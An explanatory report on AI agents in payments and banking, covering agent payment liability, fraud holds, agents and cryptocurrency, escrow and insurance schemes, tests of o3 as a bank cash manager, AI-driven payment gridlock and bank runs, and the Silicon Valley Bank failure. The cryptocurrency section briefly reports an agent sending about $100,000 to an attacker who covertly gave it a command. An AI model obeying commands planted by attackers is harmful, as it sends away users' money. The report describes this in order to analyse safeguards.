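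Carrying out a payment is a smaller problem. In *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026), a study led by Mastercard, AI agents registered cards, looked them up and completed simulated payments. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, completed all 250 payment requests. Some smaller models completed fewer than 5%, often because they stopped before starting the payment, which is safer than paying the wrong person. The system kept card details in ordinary software rather than relying on a model to repeat them correctly.

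When an authorized agent makes a mistaken payment, American law tends to leave the first loss with the user. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that if consumers give an agent their credentials, the law on electronic transfers presumes that its payments are authorized, even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. Once the consumer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, the consumer is generally not responsible for later payments. Lande (2026), a lawyer writing for banks, worries instead that agents could greatly increase banks' liability under the same law.

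PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that shoppers' grounds for a dispute also depend on whether they used a credit or debit card. At the same event, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A signed mandate would make such cases easier to decide because it shows whether the agent broke a stated limit. It would not help the buyer of the wrong $140 shoes. AP2 also leaves it to others to handle disputes.

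### When the system holds a payment

A bank that suspects fraud can hold a payment while it investigates. Fraud is so rare that most holds affect honest customers, though a hold looks safe because the bank can release the payment in seconds.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 honest payments, or about 1,000. The bank holds about 1,080 payments, and 93% of those holds are wrong. If the average fraud would have cost £2,000, the holds save £160,000. They are worthwhile only if the average wrong hold costs less than £160.

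A ten-minute hold on an online purchase costs far less than that, but the cost of a hold can rise sharply with time. An English buyer who completes a £300,000 house purchase a day late might owe the seller about £60 in interest, and may have to pay for a hotel and a second visit from the removal van. If the money is still missing ten working days after the seller serves formal notice, the seller can usually keep the £30,000 deposit and sell to someone else. A model that scores only the probability of fraud does not account for these costs, so the bank should also ask when the payment is due.

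Since October 2024, British rules have let a bank delay a payment for up to four business days after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must normally tell the customer why and cover any interest and charges the delay causes, but this does not make up for a lost sale or a ruined business relationship. Delays over suspected money laundering can last longer, because the bank may have to wait seven working days for the authorities to respond. In those cases, the law may also bar it from telling the customer the reason.

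The bank can settle many holds with a quick question to the customer. This works well when a thief has stolen a login, since the real customer will deny making the payment, but badly when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer will confirm it. If an AI agent sent the payment, the bank needs to ask the person the agent acts for, because a deceived agent would also confirm it.

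Agents may at first cause banks to hold more legitimate payments by mistake. Chua and colleagues list bot detection, extra identity checks and fraud controls among the barriers to payments by agents, and a purchase by software at 3 a.m. can look much like theft. Signed evidence of the user's instructions could help the bank distinguish an authorised purchase from theft.

If staff can check only a few payments before release, they should start with large first payments to a new account over a system where payments become final immediately, especially after a change of bank details. In the £18,000 example, calling the supplier on a number the firm already had would expose the fraud. Staff should check payments already on hold in order of deadline.

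### Agents and cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrency transfers don't pass through a bank that could hold them. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that this makes AI agents' errors unusually hard to stop or repair. Once a blockchain's computers have agreed on a transaction, nobody can erase it. The recipient may be known only by a blockchain address, so the victim may have no one to sue.

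In one cited case, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 to an attacker who had covertly given it a command. These individual incidents are weak evidence of how often agents fail, but they show how large a single error can be when nothing outside the agent caps the amount.

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and send money. If an agent launches a fraudulent one, the contract can keep taking money from new victims after the agent's owner has shut the agent down, because in most cases nobody can delete the code. Marino and Juels therefore want developers to build a kill switch into any contract an agent launches, and to test what agents can do on a blockchain before releasing them.

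Instant bank transfers are as final as cryptocurrency payments, but a bank has usually identified the owner of the receiving account, so a court can order the owner to repay. Stablecoins fall in between because their issuers can freeze coins at a given address and sometimes confiscate them. This helps only if someone acts before the thief exchanges the coins for a cryptocurrency that no issuer controls.

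A spending cap does not depend on catching the thief. Xiang and colleagues prove a limit on the loss for a wallet with a cap per period, such as a day. If an attacker controls the agent's key for a time T and the cap is c for each period of length w, the loss is at most

c × (⌈T / w⌉ + 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The loss also cannot exceed the money in the account. With a cap of $100 a day and a theft that lasts from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday, T is 2.5 days and the limit is $400, because the attacker can spend the full allowance on four different dates. Most of that loss comes from how long the owner takes to notice.

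### Escrow and insurance for agents' transactions

Caps limit the loss but don't repay it. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) presents the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of open-source rules for deciding who pays when an agent fails. The standard separates the agent's fee from any money the agent needs to do the job. A third party holds the fee in escrow until the work passes a check. Escrow is enough for a task such as writing a report. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result, the user can also buy insurance.

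In the paper's example, a user wants to change US$10 into Canadian dollars. The user and the company that runs the agent sign an agreement that defines success, and the user puts a $2 fee into escrow. An underwriter charges the user a $0.20 premium to take on the risk and asks the company for $1 of collateral. Once both have paid, the user's side approves the release of the $10. If the user acts through an AI assistant, the assistant must approve along with either the user or the underwriter. The agent then exchanges the money and submits a receipt, and an evaluator compares the result with the agreement.

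If the job succeeded, the company receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and claims the loss up to the policy's limit, and the company can lose its collateral. If the user declines the premium or the company refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

The premium depends on the estimated chance of failure p, the amount at risk M, the share s that the collateral covers, and a markup λ for the underwriter's costs and profit:

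premium = p × (1 − s) × M × (1 + λ)

For a $1,000 job with a 15% chance of failure, collateral covering half and a 20% markup, the premium is 0.15 × 0.5 × $1,000 × 1.2 = $90. Few people would spend $90 on a premium for a routine payment, so the scheme would work best for agents that rarely fail.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%, which they did not try to match to real agents. With perfect risk estimates and no markup, about 45% of users bought insurance and average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. A 10% markup kept it solvent. At a 100% markup, 13% of users bought insurance and losses fell by 24%. The collateral rule also prevented roughly 15% to 20% of failures, because some companies refused to post collateral, so their jobs did not go ahead.

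These results overstate how much the scheme helps users. The figures for users' losses leave out the premiums they paid. Losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk and sold insurance too cheaply, but in those cases the simulation counted claims as paid even after the underwriter had run out of money, when real claimants would have received nothing.

The evaluator is another weak point, because a bank receipt can prove that an exchange took place but not that the user wanted it on those terms. The agreement therefore has to define failure precisely in advance. Chandler Fang, who co-wrote the paper and founded the startup T54, calls it a "first step" and says more detailed work on risk still has to follow (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*).

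The simulation also treats every job as independent, but thousands of users may rely on the same model. If an underwriter had insured 10,000 users for $1,000 each, one faulty update could lead to $10 million in claims, minus any collateral the underwriter held. It would need enough capital to pay all the claims at once.

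## Managing a bank's cash and payments during the day

A payment that has passed every fraud and sanctions check may still have to wait until the bank has enough money in its central bank account to send it. Banks make their largest payments to each other through national systems such as Fedwire in the United States, CHAPS in Britain and Lynx in Canada. Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021) note in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that every five days Lynx's predecessor moved a sum equal to Canada's annual economic output.

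### The cost of liquidity and the cost of delay

Before the day's payments begin, a bank's cash manager decides how much liquidity to secure, usually by pledging bonds to the central bank as collateral. The bank can't use those bonds for anything else while they are pledged, so liquidity costs something even when nothing goes wrong. As customers' instructions come in, the cash manager decides which payments to send at once and which to hold. The bank can fund a held payment later with money it receives from other banks, which costs almost nothing.

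Suppose a bank has to send £50 million at 10:00 and expects to receive £50 million at 11:00. It can pledge bonds to borrow the money, at a cost of £500 for the day, and pay on time. Or it can wait and pay an hour late with the incoming money. If the delay costs £200, counting compensation and customers' annoyance, waiting is cheaper. But if part of the money has to arrive by 10:30 to complete the sale of a company, the delay could cost far more than £500.

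The incoming money may also fail to arrive. The bank then has to borrow at the end of the day, normally at a higher price than it would have paid in the morning. Castro and colleagues add up the three costs:

total cost = (c × L) + (d × D) + (b × B)

L is the liquidity a bank secures in the morning, D is the amount of payments it delays (counted again for each period of delay), and B is the amount it borrows at the end of the day. Their costs per pound are c, d and b respectively. The bank knows c and b fairly well, but d depends on its contracts and its customers' patience, and outsiders can't observe it. An AI system with a bad estimate of d will delay the wrong payments even if its calculations are correct.

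A few payments leave banks no real choice about timing. Banks must send payments to CLS, which settles currency trades, as soon as the request comes in, and they can face very large penalties for failing to make an urgent payment to a clearing house or similar institution.

### Testing a chatbot as a cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai gave three short scenarios to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and asked what it would do as a bank's cash manager. They ran each scenario ten times, using a new chat each time, and told the model nothing about how any particular payment system works. The model only gave advice, which puts it at the assistant level of their five-level scale.

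| Scenario | Money available | Payments waiting | What may happen | o3's usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent payment | $10 | Two of $1 | An urgent $10 payment next period | Hold both | 10 of 10 |
| Incoming money | $10 | One of $1, one of $2 | $2 comes in this period (90%), an urgent $10 payment next period (50%) | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Morning liquidity | Whatever the bank secures, at 1.5% | One of $5 | $5 comes in during each of two periods (99% each), an urgent $10 payment in the later one (90%) | Secure $5 | 8 of 10 |

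In the morning-liquidity scenario, delaying the $5 payment costs 1% and delaying the urgent payment costs 1.5%. Any payment still outstanding in a third period must be made then, if necessary with money borrowed at more than 1.5%. When o3 departed from its usual answers, it was more cautious, either holding both payments or securing more than $5.

Ten runs are too few to establish how reliable the model is. A model with only a 50% chance of giving its usual answer on each run would still give it in eight or more of ten runs about 5% of the time.

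Aldasoro and Desai then varied the urgent-payment scenario. Replacing "urgent" with words such as "important" or "time-sensitive" made no difference, and neither did scaling the amounts up to billions of dollars. They also lowered the probability of the urgent payment in steps from 50%. The model held both small payments in every run at probabilities down to 0.5%, in nine of ten runs at 0.25%, and in seven of ten at 0.1%.

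In a separate test, ChatGPT's agent mode opened an online form and answered multiple-choice questions about cash management without help. In one question, a client who usually transferred between $1 million and $5 million asked for several transfers of $50 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag the instructions, and in cases like this it tended to ask for a person to step in. That is the right response, but it was one of the listed options. An agent working through a real queue would have to notice the unusual request by itself.

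Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in the International Monetary Fund's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, cite these experiments as showing that AI agents can manage liquidity independently. This overstates the evidence, since no money moved and the model's decisions never affected the situations it faced later. The experiments are also old for this field. Aldasoro and Desai repeated the key scenarios on GPT-5 and got similar answers, but newer models have since replaced GPT-5 too.

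### Right answers and wrong figures

The urgent-payment prompt gave no costs, so it has no single right answer, but the costs that would justify o3's choice are easy to work out. Holding a $1 payment causes a certain delay. Sending it leaves the bank $1 short if the urgent payment arrives, which happens with probability q. Holding is better only if a shortfall costs more than 1/q times as much as the delay, which is twice as much when q is 50% and 1,000 times as much when q is 0.1%. Yet o3's advice was mostly the same at both probabilities. A missed payment to a clearing house might cost 1,000 times as much as a delay, but a bank that can borrow the missing dollar for a few hours has little reason to hold anything back.

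In the incoming-money scenario, a bank that sends $1 has $9 left. It will be short only if the expected $2 doesn't arrive and the urgent payment does, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If it sends the $2 payment instead, it has $8 left, or $10 if the money comes in, so the chance of a shortfall is still 5%, but the shortfall would be $2 rather than $1. If the costs of delay and of a shortfall both grow in proportion to the amounts, sending $2 is worthwhile whenever sending $1 is, and worth twice as much. Aldasoro and Desai also describe o3's choice as not fully optimal.

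o3 missed a safer plan. The model proposed sending the $1 payment and holding the $2 payment until it saw whether the extra $2 arrived. If the money came and the bank then sent the $2 payment, it would have $9 left and could not make an urgent payment of $10. If the bank instead held both payments until the extra $2 arrived, then sent only the $2 payment, it would still have $10.

A bigger problem is that o3's choices were inconsistent across scenarios. When Aldasoro and Desai cut the chance of incoming money from 90% to 10%, o3 still sent the $1, although the chance of a shortfall had risen to 45%. In the urgent-payment scenario, it would not send $1 at a 1% risk. No single set of costs for delays and shortfalls can justify both choices. Because the model was consistent within each scenario, a bank that measured only how often it repeated its answers would have rated it highly.

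For morning liquidity, $5 is the right amount. The bank uses it for the waiting payment and then needs both incoming payments to fund the urgent one. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and the urgent payment itself has a 90% chance of arising, so the chance of a shortfall is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%

The summary of o3's reasoning gives the probability of having to borrow as 0.00045, which is about 40 times too low. This figure also doesn't match the probability that both incoming payments fail, which is 0.00009 once the 90% is included.

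The error doesn't change the decision, because securing $10 instead of $5 would cost more than it saves on average. Securing $5 costs 7.5 cents. If end-of-day borrowing costs 2%, a typical shortfall costs another 25 cents (15 for delaying the urgent payment and 10 for borrowing $5). With a 1.8% chance of a shortfall, that adds less than half a cent on average. Securing $10 would cost 15 cents. Securing nothing would leave the bank short about 90% of the time, at an average cost of about 23 cents. The extra $5 would pay for itself only if the chance of a shortfall were above 30%, and both the true figure and o3's are below that.

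If missing the urgent payment brought a $20 penalty, the penalty would cost 36 cents on average at the true probability, and the bank should spend 7.5 cents more to avoid it. At o3's probability, the penalty would seem to cost less than a cent on average, so the bank would risk it. A tester who checked only the answer to the original question would have missed this mistake. Ordinary software can calculate such probabilities exactly, so a bank has little reason to let a language model estimate them.

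### When every bank waits

A bank that delays payments saves money partly at the expense of other banks, which receive their money later. Suppose every bank quickly passes on 90p of each pound it receives. Then £1 of starting money supports £10 of payments as it moves from bank to bank (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If every bank becomes slightly more cautious and passes on 80p, the same £1 supports only £5 of payments, half as much as before.

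Real systems are more complicated, but Afonso and Shin found this kind of multiplier in a model they fitted to Fedwire. In the model, caution that was sensible for a single bank seriously harmed the system, because it gave other banks a reason to be more cautious too. Something similar happened in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when damaged communications kept some banks from sending payments and others held back because the payments they were expecting had not arrived.

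This danger seems to remain even though central banks have supplied commercial banks with far more money since 2008. Afonso, Duffie and colleagues found in *How Abundant Are Reserves?* that American banks' outgoing payments still depend heavily on the payments they have just received, even when reserves are large.

AI could make such a freeze more likely if many banks use similar systems. Suppose banks A and B each owe the other £50 million this morning. Securing the liquidity to pay costs a bank £500, and delaying a payment until the afternoon costs £200. If A pays in the morning and B waits, A bears £500, and B bears only £200 because it can pay in the afternoon with A's money. If both pay in the morning, each bears £500. If both wait, no money arrives, so each has to secure liquidity anyway and bears £700. Each bank would therefore like the other to pay first. Two cash managers with different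 habits may well end up with one paying and one waiting, for a total cost of £700. Two copies of the same model in the same situation will tend to make the same choice, so the total is more likely to be £1,000 or £1,400. A model that holds payments as readily as o3 makes the £1,400 total more likely.

The scenarios that Aldasoro and Desai used could not show this, because the model considered only its own bank's costs and its choices did not affect incoming payments. Castro and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to study two banks that affect each other. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different choices and gradually favors those that cost less. Each program had data on its own bank's payments and costs, but no information that the other bank was learning too.

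In a simple version with two periods, bank B owed 15 units early and 5 late, while bank A owed nothing early and 15 late. A's cheapest choice is to secure no funds, because B's early payment will cover A's late one. B receives nothing in time and has to secure all 20. Within 50 practice days, both programs had learned to choose amounts close to these. If B held back its early payment, A would have to find 15 of its own.

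Castro and colleagues then used data on hourly payments between two real Canadian banks over 380 business days. Both programs began by securing about half of the available collateral and learned to secure less. They never settled on one amount, probably because each kept changing the conditions the other was learning from. When delay was cheaper than liquidity, the program for the bank with fewer payments learned to cut its liquidity and wait for the other bank's money. Nobody had instructed it to rely on the other bank, but doing so minimized its costs.

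So a trained system can delay payments because waiting saves money, and a chatbot can delay them because it is cautious. Neither study shows how often this would lead to gridlock. Castro and colleagues let banks split payments into any fraction, which removes the main reason to hold back cash for a large payment, and they left out urgent payments. They also assumed that the central bank would always cover any shortfall at the end of the day. With only two banks, a delay can't spread far.

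Research on larger groups is just beginning. Danisman, Desai and colleagues (2026) presented *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* at a conference on payments. The closest published results come from simulated bank runs. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, had copies of the same model play 15 depositors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a bank over 12 rounds. The bank could survive if they stayed, but each withdrawal forced it to sell assets at a discount. The bank failed in 77% of trials across seven leading models, and in every trial with four of them. In a similar test with eight lenders to one borrower, 83% of trials ended in default.

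Those percentages probably exaggerate the danger for payments. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator used it to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. A depositor who reports 10% every round has a 72% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, so mild doubts can add up to a bank run. A held payment also does less lasting damage than a forced sale. In a third test, where agents had to pledge money to a project and hesitating destroyed nothing, only 23% of the simulations failed. Payments probably fall between these two cases, since a short delay is harmless but a missed deadline may not be.

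The most useful finding for payment systems is that the share of failures fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to stay. The commitments worked if enough agents made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. Fu and colleagues found that agents did not have to be paid to commit.

Some payment systems already have a similar tool: throughput rules, which require banks to send a certain share of the day's payments by set times. In the simulations in *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007), such a rule led banks to secure more liquidity when delaying payments cost them little, which is when they would otherwise be most tempted to wait. CHAPS and Lynx can also find payments that offset each other and settle them together, so a circle of debts need not get stuck. But the central software can match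 only payments that banks have submitted, not those an AI system is holding in a bank's internal queue.

### What can run within limits

A large bank makes hundreds of these payments a day, so a person who had to approve each one would cause delays of their own. In a shorter policy brief on their experiments, Aldasoro and Desai recommend starting with low-risk work such as queues of non-urgent payments, keeping people closely involved, and simulating many agents together before a whole system adopts them. Davidovic and Tourpe want AI to stay upstream, where it can plan and propose, while fixed rules decide whether a payment has authority to go out. Both suggestions fit a division like this one:

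| Action | Who carries it out | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send an ordinary payment | The AI system | A minimum balance and a cap on net payments to any one bank |
| Hold a non-urgent payment | The AI system, for a limited time | Other software alerts a person well before the deadline |
| Secure more liquidity | The AI system, up to a cap | An unnecessary increase costs little |
| Secure less than the usual minimum | A person | The saving is small and a shortfall may be expensive |
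| Make a payment that must go at once | A fixed rule | A person steps in if the money is not there |
| Send a payment far outside a client's normal pattern | A person | Nobody can recall it after settlement |
| Stop paying a particular bank | A person | Other banks may notice and do the same |
| Borrow at the end of the day | A person | The need to borrow may be a sign of deeper trouble |

The time limit on holding payments matters most for a model like o3, which errs mostly on the side of caution. A minimum balance alone would make matters worse, because it only guards against sending too much. The bank should also track how much its system is holding compared with the same hour on a normal day.

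When incoming payments fall well below normal, a person should look first at urgent payments that the bank does not yet have the money to make, starting with the earliest deadline. They should then look at the banks whose payments are late. If one of them has a computer fault, the money will probably arrive once the fault is fixed. If several are waiting for each other to pay, a phone call between cash managers may get one of them to go first.

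## Lending to a bank that is running out of money

A bank that still cannot make its payments after delaying some of them and borrowing in the ordinary way needs a liquidity injection, meaning cash from outside. If the bank belongs to a larger group, its parent company may supply the money, because the parent loses its investment if the bank fails. Other banks may also help, as in March 2023, when eleven large American banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, a California bank whose customers were leaving. But private lenders want to be repaid, and a bank usually asks for help when repayment looks least certain.

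That leaves the central bank, which can create the money it lends. The United States also has the Federal Home Loan Banks (FHLBs), government-sponsored lenders owned by their member banks. American banks typically borrow from them before turning to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lenders of Next-to-Last and Last Resort*. But an FHLB has to sell bonds to fund its loans, which takes time.

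An emergency loan gives a bank time but doesn't make it any richer. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 and holds bonds that would sell for $95 today but will pay $105 in three years. If the interest on the loan is low enough, the bank can use it to pay the depositors who leave and hold the bonds until they pay out. If the bonds will only ever pay $90, the loan still lets the first depositors withdraw in full, but the loss falls on whoever is left.

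### From request to announcement

Preparation starts well before the emergency. A bank has to file paperwork with the Fed, post collateral and ideally make test runs, and getting access can take weeks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (2023). A bank that has signed up and pledged collateral in advance can borrow quickly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve's Discount Window* notes. The discount window is the Fed's standing facility for lending to banks. An emergency loan then goes through six steps:

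| Step | What software can calculate | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Request | When the money will run out at the current rate of withdrawals | Whether to ask, since news of the request may frighten more depositors |
| Solvency | Assets minus debts, at given prices | Which prices to use, and whether the bank has a future |
| Collateral | The market value of bonds, less a safety margin | What untraded loans are worth, and which assets to accept |
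| Terms | The largest loan the collateral supports, and the interest due | The rate, the length, and how much risk the public should bear |
| Transfer | Whether the collateral has arrived | Whether to keep the transfer system open late or skip a check |
| Announcement | Very little | What to say, and when |

The safety margin is called a haircut. A bank can borrow V × (1 − h) against collateral worth V with a haircut of h. According to Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, the Fed's haircuts on government bonds and similar securities were between 1% and 5% before March 2023, so a bank could borrow at least $19 billion against $20 billion of these securities.

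Officials can also lend more than the market value of a bank's collateral. In March 2023 the Fed opened an emergency program that valued bonds at face value. If a bond with a face value of $100 trades at $83, a $100 loan against it leaves $17 without collateral. The Fed could still demand that $17 from the borrowing bank, and the Treasury pledged $25 billion against losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support*. Fed staff documented how the program met the legal conditions for emergency lending, and the Treasury approved it, according to GAO (2023), the audit office of the US Congress.

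The transfer is the commitment step, because once the central bank credits the borrower's account, the borrower can pay its departing depositors within minutes, and those payments are final. If the loan was a mistake, good collateral lets at least the central bank recover its losses. Announcing the loan is a second commitment step, because nobody can take back the news that a bank needed rescuing. Refusing to lend also has a deadline, usually when the bank next opens. If the authorities close the bank instead, they can't realistically reopen it.

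### Silicon Valley Bank's last two days

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets and served mainly technology start-ups and their investors. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors.

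Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 9 March 2023. That evening and the following morning, SVB told its supervisors that it expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March. These amounts were 25% and 62% of its deposits, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*. In 2008, the American bank Wachovia lost 4.4% of its deposits over 19 days, an average daily rate roughly one-hundredth of SVB's on 9 March.

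Scott and Kortje (2025), in *Lender of Last Resort*, reconstruct SVB's attempts to borrow on 9 March, largely from Wall Street Journal reporting. SVB first asked the FHLB of San Francisco for $20 billion, against collateral it had already pledged there. It was too late in the business day for the FHLB to sell the bonds that would fund the loan. SVB then asked it to move $20 billion of that collateral to the Fed. But the FHLB first had to recalculate how much collateral it needed to keep for SVB's existing loans, and could not finish that day.

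SVB next asked BNY Mellon, the bank that held its securities, to send $20 billion of them to the Fed. BNY Mellon agreed to work past its cut-off time. But the Fed required a test trade first, and its transfer system closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, before the test could take place. The Fed declined to keep the system open. Its Board of Governors reportedly learned of the run only at 3 p.m., which may have left too little time to arrange an extension.

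SVB ended the day about $1 billion overdrawn. The collateral reached the Fed the next morning, but California's banking regulator closed the bank at 8:15 a.m. Pacific time, before it opened.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* is consistent with this account. SVB had pledged little collateral to the discount window, had made no test transactions there, and could not quickly move securities from its custodian or the FHLB. The Fed concluded that poor preparation may have hastened the failure, but that emergency funding might not have prevented it.

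### What faster software would have changed

Software could have removed most of the delays on 9 March. A program can recalculate collateral requirements in seconds, and with the right connections it could have made the test trade and the transfer before 7 p.m. With the $20 billion from BNY Mellon and the $5.3 billion it had pledged to the Fed at the end of 2022, SVB could have borrowed up to about $25 billion. That would have covered Thursday's overdraft and left $24 billion for Friday, when customers wanted to withdraw more than $100 billion. SVB would have run out of money again unless the loan had calmed them.

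Having all the collateral in place beforehand would have helped much more. At the end of 2022, the bonds SVB meant to hold to maturity had a market value of $76.2 billion. With a 5% haircut, they would have supported a loan of about $72 billion. Scott and Kortje estimate that SVB needed $101 billion, so it would have had to borrow the other $29 billion against its $74 billion of customer loans. Those loans have no market price, and the FHLB already had a claim on part of SVB's assets for money it had lent the bank.

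Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate that SVB "did not have enough cash or collateral". Scott and Kortje believe SVB's assets could have supported much larger loans, and complain that the Fed has never made clear whether Barr meant everything SVB owned or only what it had already pledged. Without the Fed's calculation, outsiders can't determine whether SVB could have borrowed much more.

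It is just as hard to say whether SVB was solvent. Its accounts showed about $16 billion more in assets than in debts, but this counted its long-term bonds at $15.1 billion above their market price. At market prices only about $0.9 billion was left, and a fall of little more than 1% in the value of its loans would have wiped that out. Scott and Kortje call the bank solvent, while the California regulator gave insolvency as one of its reasons for closing it. Software could calculate both figures instantly, but the choice between them depends partly on whether the bank can keep its bonds until they mature, which in a run depends on whether the central bank lends. A system that waits for proof of solvency before lending may therefore make the bank insolvent.

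Two other banks received the help that SVB did not. Signature Bank lost 20% of its deposits on 10 March. The Fed kept its transfer system open late for Signature but refused some of the bank's loans as collateral because the borrowers had foreign partners. By Sunday afternoon Signature faced $7.9 billion in withdrawal requests with $3 billion in liquid assets, and New York's regulator closed it. First Republic borrowed up to $109 billion from the discount window, on top of the $30 billion from other banks. It survived until 1 May, but it was paying more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its assets. These cases suggest that a fast loan cannot rescue a bank whose customers have lost confidence in it and whose assets earn too little. They don't show that emergency lending generally fails, because all three banks had unusually nervous depositors.

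Lending to a bank that later fails can still be worthwhile because, as the Richmond Fed points out, it can save the bank from having to sell assets at prices low enough to reduce the value of other banks' holdings. The three failures cost the federal deposit insurance fund about $38 billion. Scott and Kortje count runs on 21 other banks after SVB's.

Better monitoring might have helped SVB in 2022, but the bank's own stress test had already shown in August that it would be about $18 billion short in a 30-day crisis. In October its managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the liquidity the bank appeared to need by roughly $13 billion. The test also assumed that many departing customers would take more than 30 days to leave. An AI system using the same assumptions would also have underestimated how much liquidity the bank needed, though it would have produced the estimate faster.

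### When customers' agents move the money

SVB's customers coordinated their withdrawals through group chats and phone calls. AI agents that manage bank accounts could remove even the delay this involved. If thousands of agents have instructions to keep their users' money safe, and all read the same worrying press release, they could start moving deposits within minutes. Many would probably run on the same model and reach the same conclusion. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) expects most financial institutions to end up using the same few models, and their customers are likely to do the same.

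Agents could also drain a sound bank even if its depositors had no fear that it would fail. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash, and a rival starts paying half a percentage point more. A customer with $20,000 would gain $100 a year by switching, which many people would not bother to do. An agent told to find the best rate would switch with almost no effort. If such agents control 20% of the deposits, $20 billion could leave in an afternoon, and the bank would be $5 billion short of cash. Insured deposits, which usually stay put in a crisis, would leave as quickly as the rest.

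Banks plan for much slower withdrawals. International liquidity rules test whether a bank could survive 30 days of stress in which at least 10% of its uninsured household deposits leave. Even a correct estimate of the month's withdrawals would be little help if they all came in one morning. American rules also restrict weaker banks from taking deposits placed by brokers, because those deposits tend to move to whichever bank pays the highest rate. But those rules govern banks, and a bank often cannot tell which software ordered a transfer from a customer's own account, so it may not know how much of its funding an AI agent could move.

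This danger is still mostly hypothetical, and several things limit it. An agent needs an account at another bank to send the money to, daily transfer limits slow large withdrawals, and ordinary American transfers can take a day or two. A good agent might also leave deposits of up to $250,000 where they are, because they are insured. The money usually ends up at another bank, which could lend it back. A bank could impose new limits once withdrawals had started, but customers might take that as a sign that it was failing.

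### The case for automatic loans

If bank runs take minutes, a committee that needs an evening to decide will act too late. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) therefore propose liquidity facilities that start without human intervention when conditions agreed in advance are met. They argue that after a shock, a bank should stay in the market if it expects the shock to pass, and perhaps buy assets that others are selling in panic, but should sell first if it expects a crisis, because the last to sell may go bankrupt. Since AI systems process news quickly and can observe each other's moves, Danielsson and Uthemann expect these systems to absorb small shocks but turn large ones into crises within hours or minutes.

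The systems would also take into account what the central bank is likely to do. Suppose a depositor has $1 million above the insurance limit and sees a 20% chance that the bank will fail unless the central bank lends. A failure would cost the depositor $100,000, and moving the money costs $5,000 in fees and effort. Staying makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 5%. If the central bank will lend with probability a, and its loan would save the bank, the depositor stays only if

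20% × (1 − a) < 5%

which means that a must be above 75%. A vague promise of help would not stop this depositor from leaving, but a published rule that the central bank was certain to follow would. In an earlier column, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, also argued that having such facilities could rule out some crises altogether.

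There are two proposals for this kind of lending. The simpler one opens access to central bank money when market indicators cross set thresholds. In the more ambitious one, the central bank's own AI would query private firms' AI systems about how they would react, simulate possible responses and carry out the best one, either by itself or under human supervision. The supporting model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) is theoretical, so it can show how AI might speed up a crisis but not how likely that is.

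### Objections and replies

A guaranteed loan could make banks careless, because a bank that knows money will arrive automatically has less reason to hold its own. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Danielsson and Uthemann want safeguards against it, which might include collateral requirements and haircuts set in advance. A central bank could also charge a high rate and lend only against collateral it already holds, which would push banks to make the preparations that SVB neglected.

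Haircuts protect the central bank better than they protect everyone else. Suppose a bank has assets worth $90 billion and owes depositors $100 billion, half of it insured. If the authorities close it at once and all depositors share the $10 billion loss equally, the insurance fund bears $5 billion. Now suppose an automatic facility first lends the bank $40 billion against its best bonds, and uninsured depositors use the money to leave. The central bank is repaid in full, so its accounts show no loss. That leaves $50 billion for the remaining $60 billion of deposits, of which $50 billion is insured, so the insurance fund's loss rises to $8.3 billion.

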